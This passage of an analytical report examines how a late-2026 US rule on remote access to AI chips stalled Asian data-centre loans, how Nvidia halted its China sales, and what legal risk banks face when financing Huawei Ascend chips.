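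An operator can't easily get around the limit by splitting chips between buildings. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also covers chips that someone else exported years ago, if their owner now wants to use them for a large Chinese customer. The firm advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and the method of adding up sites before public comments close on 19 January 2027.

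### The loans that stalled

Bloomberg reported on 25 November that four loans worth a total of $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the article and named three of the borrowers. The fourth loan is probably the $300 million one for a data centre in Thailand described in *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, because adding it to the other three gives $7.75 billion.

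| Borrower | Loan, million dollars | Chinese customers named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | 6,600 | ByteDance | Some lenders held off to investigate further |
| Aolani | 480 | ByteDance | Five lenders discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo | 372 | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| Unnamed Thai data centre | 300 | – | A private credit fund withdrew |

Bridge, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, makes up 85% of the total and wants the money for sites in Malaysia. The loan for Digital Halo, another operator in Malaysia, was fully underwritten, so the arrangers must cover the share of any bank that drops out. DBS, a large Singaporean bank, was arranging the loan for Aolani, a cloud company based in Singapore.

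By the end of November, none of the four loans had been reported cancelled. But Singapore loan bankers expected financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, Faisal reported.

Reuters found two more cases in early December, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to rent out Nvidia chips, had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had not drawn any of it. Its lenders, including Citigroup and ING, were asking whether it could legally bring the chips into Indonesia. The arrangers' efforts to bring in more banks had stalled.

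The other case is PaleBlueDot, a Californian company that wants about $600 million for a site in South Korea. South Korea isn't one of the five countries, and an American company would be exempt from that part of the rule anyway. But the site is meant to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, so lenders want to know whether the project needs a licence. Moving a project to another country therefore doesn't help if lenders' concern is the customer.

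Despite these delays, data-centre financing in Asia-Pacific grew in 2026. Borrowers raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures in AsiaOne. The four delayed loans total $7.75 billion, equal to about a fifth of that amount, but most of this may not be in Dealogic's figure because the deals were unfinished.

The French bank Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated loans for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023, of which only $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. The smaller figure seems to understate the lending the rule could affect. Bridge alone is seeking nearly twice that amount, and a project can depend on a Chinese tenant without having a Chinese owner.

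### What the banks are asking for

A bank that lends to a data centre expects to be repaid from the fees the centre's customers pay. Suppose an operator borrows $400 million at 7%, so it owes $28 million a year in interest. It earns $60 million a year after running costs, of which $40 million comes from a Chinese tenant. If the tenant has to leave for lack of a licence, the operator earns only $20 million a year and can't pay the interest.

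It may be even worse off, because it still has to pay for the electricity and building work it has ordered, as Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters.

Banks can deal with this risk in the loan contract. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to Bridge's loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls. A breach could let the lenders declare a default and then demand early repayment. The clause gives Bridge a strong reason to check its tenants, but it is less useful to the banks once Bridge has spent the money on buildings and lost the customer who was going to pay for them.

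Purush described a safer arrangement, in which the borrower has to show a US licence before drawing money to buy chips, so the bank still has its money if the licence never comes. Reuters' sources said that lenders may also lean towards cancelling a signed loan if the borrower hasn't drawn it and can't get a licence, which is Zankore's position.

Banks will also want to know much more about tenants. If the operator of a foreign data centre can't or won't say who owns it, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use, so a secretive operator may struggle to buy chips. The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk is a data centre's mix of customers rather than its location. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's large banks have begun reviewing their data-centre clients.

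The banks had another reason for caution besides the November rule. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reported the new clause the day before the rule took effect and described Bridge as a former supplier to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Citigroup and JPMorgan had lent in 2025 to a data-centre operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to Campbell, in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. The banks would probably have tightened their contracts somewhat even without the new rule, but so many delays in a single week are hard to explain by Megaspeed alone.

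Some lenders are also trying to reduce the risk on loans they have already made. DBS was working on a deal of about $1 billion to pass part of its possible losses to investors, but the news slowed it down, 中财网 reported. S&P analysts expect operators and lenders to stay cautious about new projects even if Washington withdraws the rule, because they have seen how far US policy can reach. What happened between May and November supports this view, since the government changed what it expected of data centres in less than six months and a loan can easily last five years.

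### Chinese buyers lose two sources of Nvidia chips

Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia said it had also stopped selling its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

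These sales had been legal since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider applications for chips like the H200 case by case. The US government took 25% of the proceeds. The November rule doesn't forbid such sales, so Nvidia's decision must have had another cause, perhaps political pressure in Washington or resistance in Beijing.

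The $2.4 billion compares with less than $890 million of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the previous quarter, and with the $3 billion or so a quarter that Huawei expected from Ascend, so Nvidia was catching up quickly when it stopped. At October's exchange rate, $2.4 billion is about 16 billion yuan, slightly more than Huawei's whole loan, and would pay for around 64,000 Ascend 950DTs at September's price. Huawei can't make that many extra chips in a quarter, so the halt is more likely to lengthen its queue of customers and support its prices than to raise its output soon.

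Renting had become harder even before the rule. Nvidia was telling its cloud partners abroad to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), and the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure measures business rather than loans, so it can't be added to the $7.8 billion.

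SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run the finished ones abroad. That makes sense under the threshold, because training a large model takes many chips working together, while copies of a finished model can run at small, separate sites.

Smuggled chips are still available. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule appeared. GPU Mart, which says the rule caused the surge, has an interest in making its market look busy, but some owners may well be selling chips they can no longer rent to Chinese customers.

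### The risk in financing Ascend chips

A Chinese company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips doesn't need an American chip supplier, but it is still subject to US export rules. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips, such as the 910B, 910C and 910D, could breach those rules. It had first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but then softened the wording.

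Huawei is on the Entity List, so a foundry that uses American tools or software generally needs a licence to make advanced chips for it. The department reasons that a chip made without a required licence comes from a violation, even if later owners paid for it honestly.

The department then relies on General Prohibition Ten, a part of the export regulations that covers anyone who deals in an item knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. It explicitly covers financing: a person may not "sell, transfer, export, reexport, finance, order, buy", store, use or service such an item. Under these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probably true, so a bank can't protect itself by declining to ask, and the guidance makes it even harder to claim ignorance.

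The guidance predates the Ascend 950 chips, but its reasoning applies to them too. The department was concerned with Chinese chips powerful enough to fall under its controls, and one way to qualify is to have a TPP of at least 4,800. The 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000 and the 950PR about 7,200.

A careful bank would first ask how closely its loan is tied to particular chips. A loan to buy Ascend servers, secured by those servers, carries the most risk. The bank would be financing the servers directly, and if the borrower defaulted, it would have to seize and sell them, which the prohibition also covers. A loan to a company that owns some Ascend chips among many other assets carries less risk.

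Next, the bank could ask for the licences. Under the guidance, buyers should check with their supplier that the department authorised both the transfer of the design to the foundry and the delivery of the finished chips. Huawei is unlikely to have these licences. The bank would then have to decide whether the violation is probable enough to count as knowledge, and most international banks would presumably refuse to lend rather than take that risk.

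Huawei's October loan falls between these cases. Its reported uses include general corporate purposes, which do not tie the money to any particular chip. This vague wording gives the banks some protection, but less if they knew that Huawei would spend the money on Ascend production, as Bloomberg's sources suggest it would.

A civil fine can be as much as twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations are also crimes. If US officials treated the entire loan as one forbidden transaction, the maximum fine would be 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion. That would be an extreme reading, since Huawei spends most of its money on other things.

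US rules can also reach Chinese banks, as ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank all have branches in New York. But China's commerce ministry responded to the guidance by warning that anyone who helped to enforce it might break Chinese law. A state-owned bank that refused to lend to Huawei because of the guidance could therefore get into trouble in China, whereas a foreign bank with little business there can decline to lend.

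The choice is difficult for a buyer such as Malaysia. Within a week of the guidance, Deputy Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would build a national AI system on Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry said that the project was private and that the government had not endorsed it. Bloomberg reported that in 2026 Huawei was again exploring Malaysia as a market.

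By then the alternative, Nvidia's advanced chips, had also become less attractive. Since November a Malaysian company has generally needed a US licence to buy them, and the US government may refuse it or take months to decide. The company could buy Ascend chips sooner, if Huawei had any to spare, but might then struggle to get an international bank to finance them. A bank financing Nvidia chips can make the licence a condition of the loan and wait for it, but there is probably no equivalent document for Ascend chips.

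### Whether the rules help Huawei

The US government's main argument for the November rule is that renting a chip gives a company the same computing power as owning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule's text adds that models trained on such chips could help a foreign military develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Supporters of a hard line on China also want to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power so that the United States stays ahead.

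Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued the opposite for years. In April he said that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese companies can't get Nvidia chips, they will buy from Huawei and its rivals instead, and their engineers will write software for Ascend. Nvidia gains if this argument succeeds, but that doesn't make it wrong. Chinese companies are already moving their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers.

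The disagreement is partly about timing. Huawei can't meet existing demand in 2026 and 2027, so a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia will often end up with fewer chips, as the US government intends. Over a longer period, Huawei and its foundry can use guaranteed customers and higher prices to justify more factories, and a seven-year loan lasts long enough for both effects to matter.

The argument is weaker for lenders. A Western bank that gives up a loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia can't safely replace it with one for Ascend chips, because the 2025 guidance makes Ascend chips harder to finance. It is more likely to lend for data centres with American or Japanese tenants. Chinese banks could finance some of the abandoned projects, but the data centres would still need US licences for their Nvidia chips. The rules therefore seem more likely to leave Chinese banks as the main lenders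 for Chinese chips than to bring Huawei new lenders.
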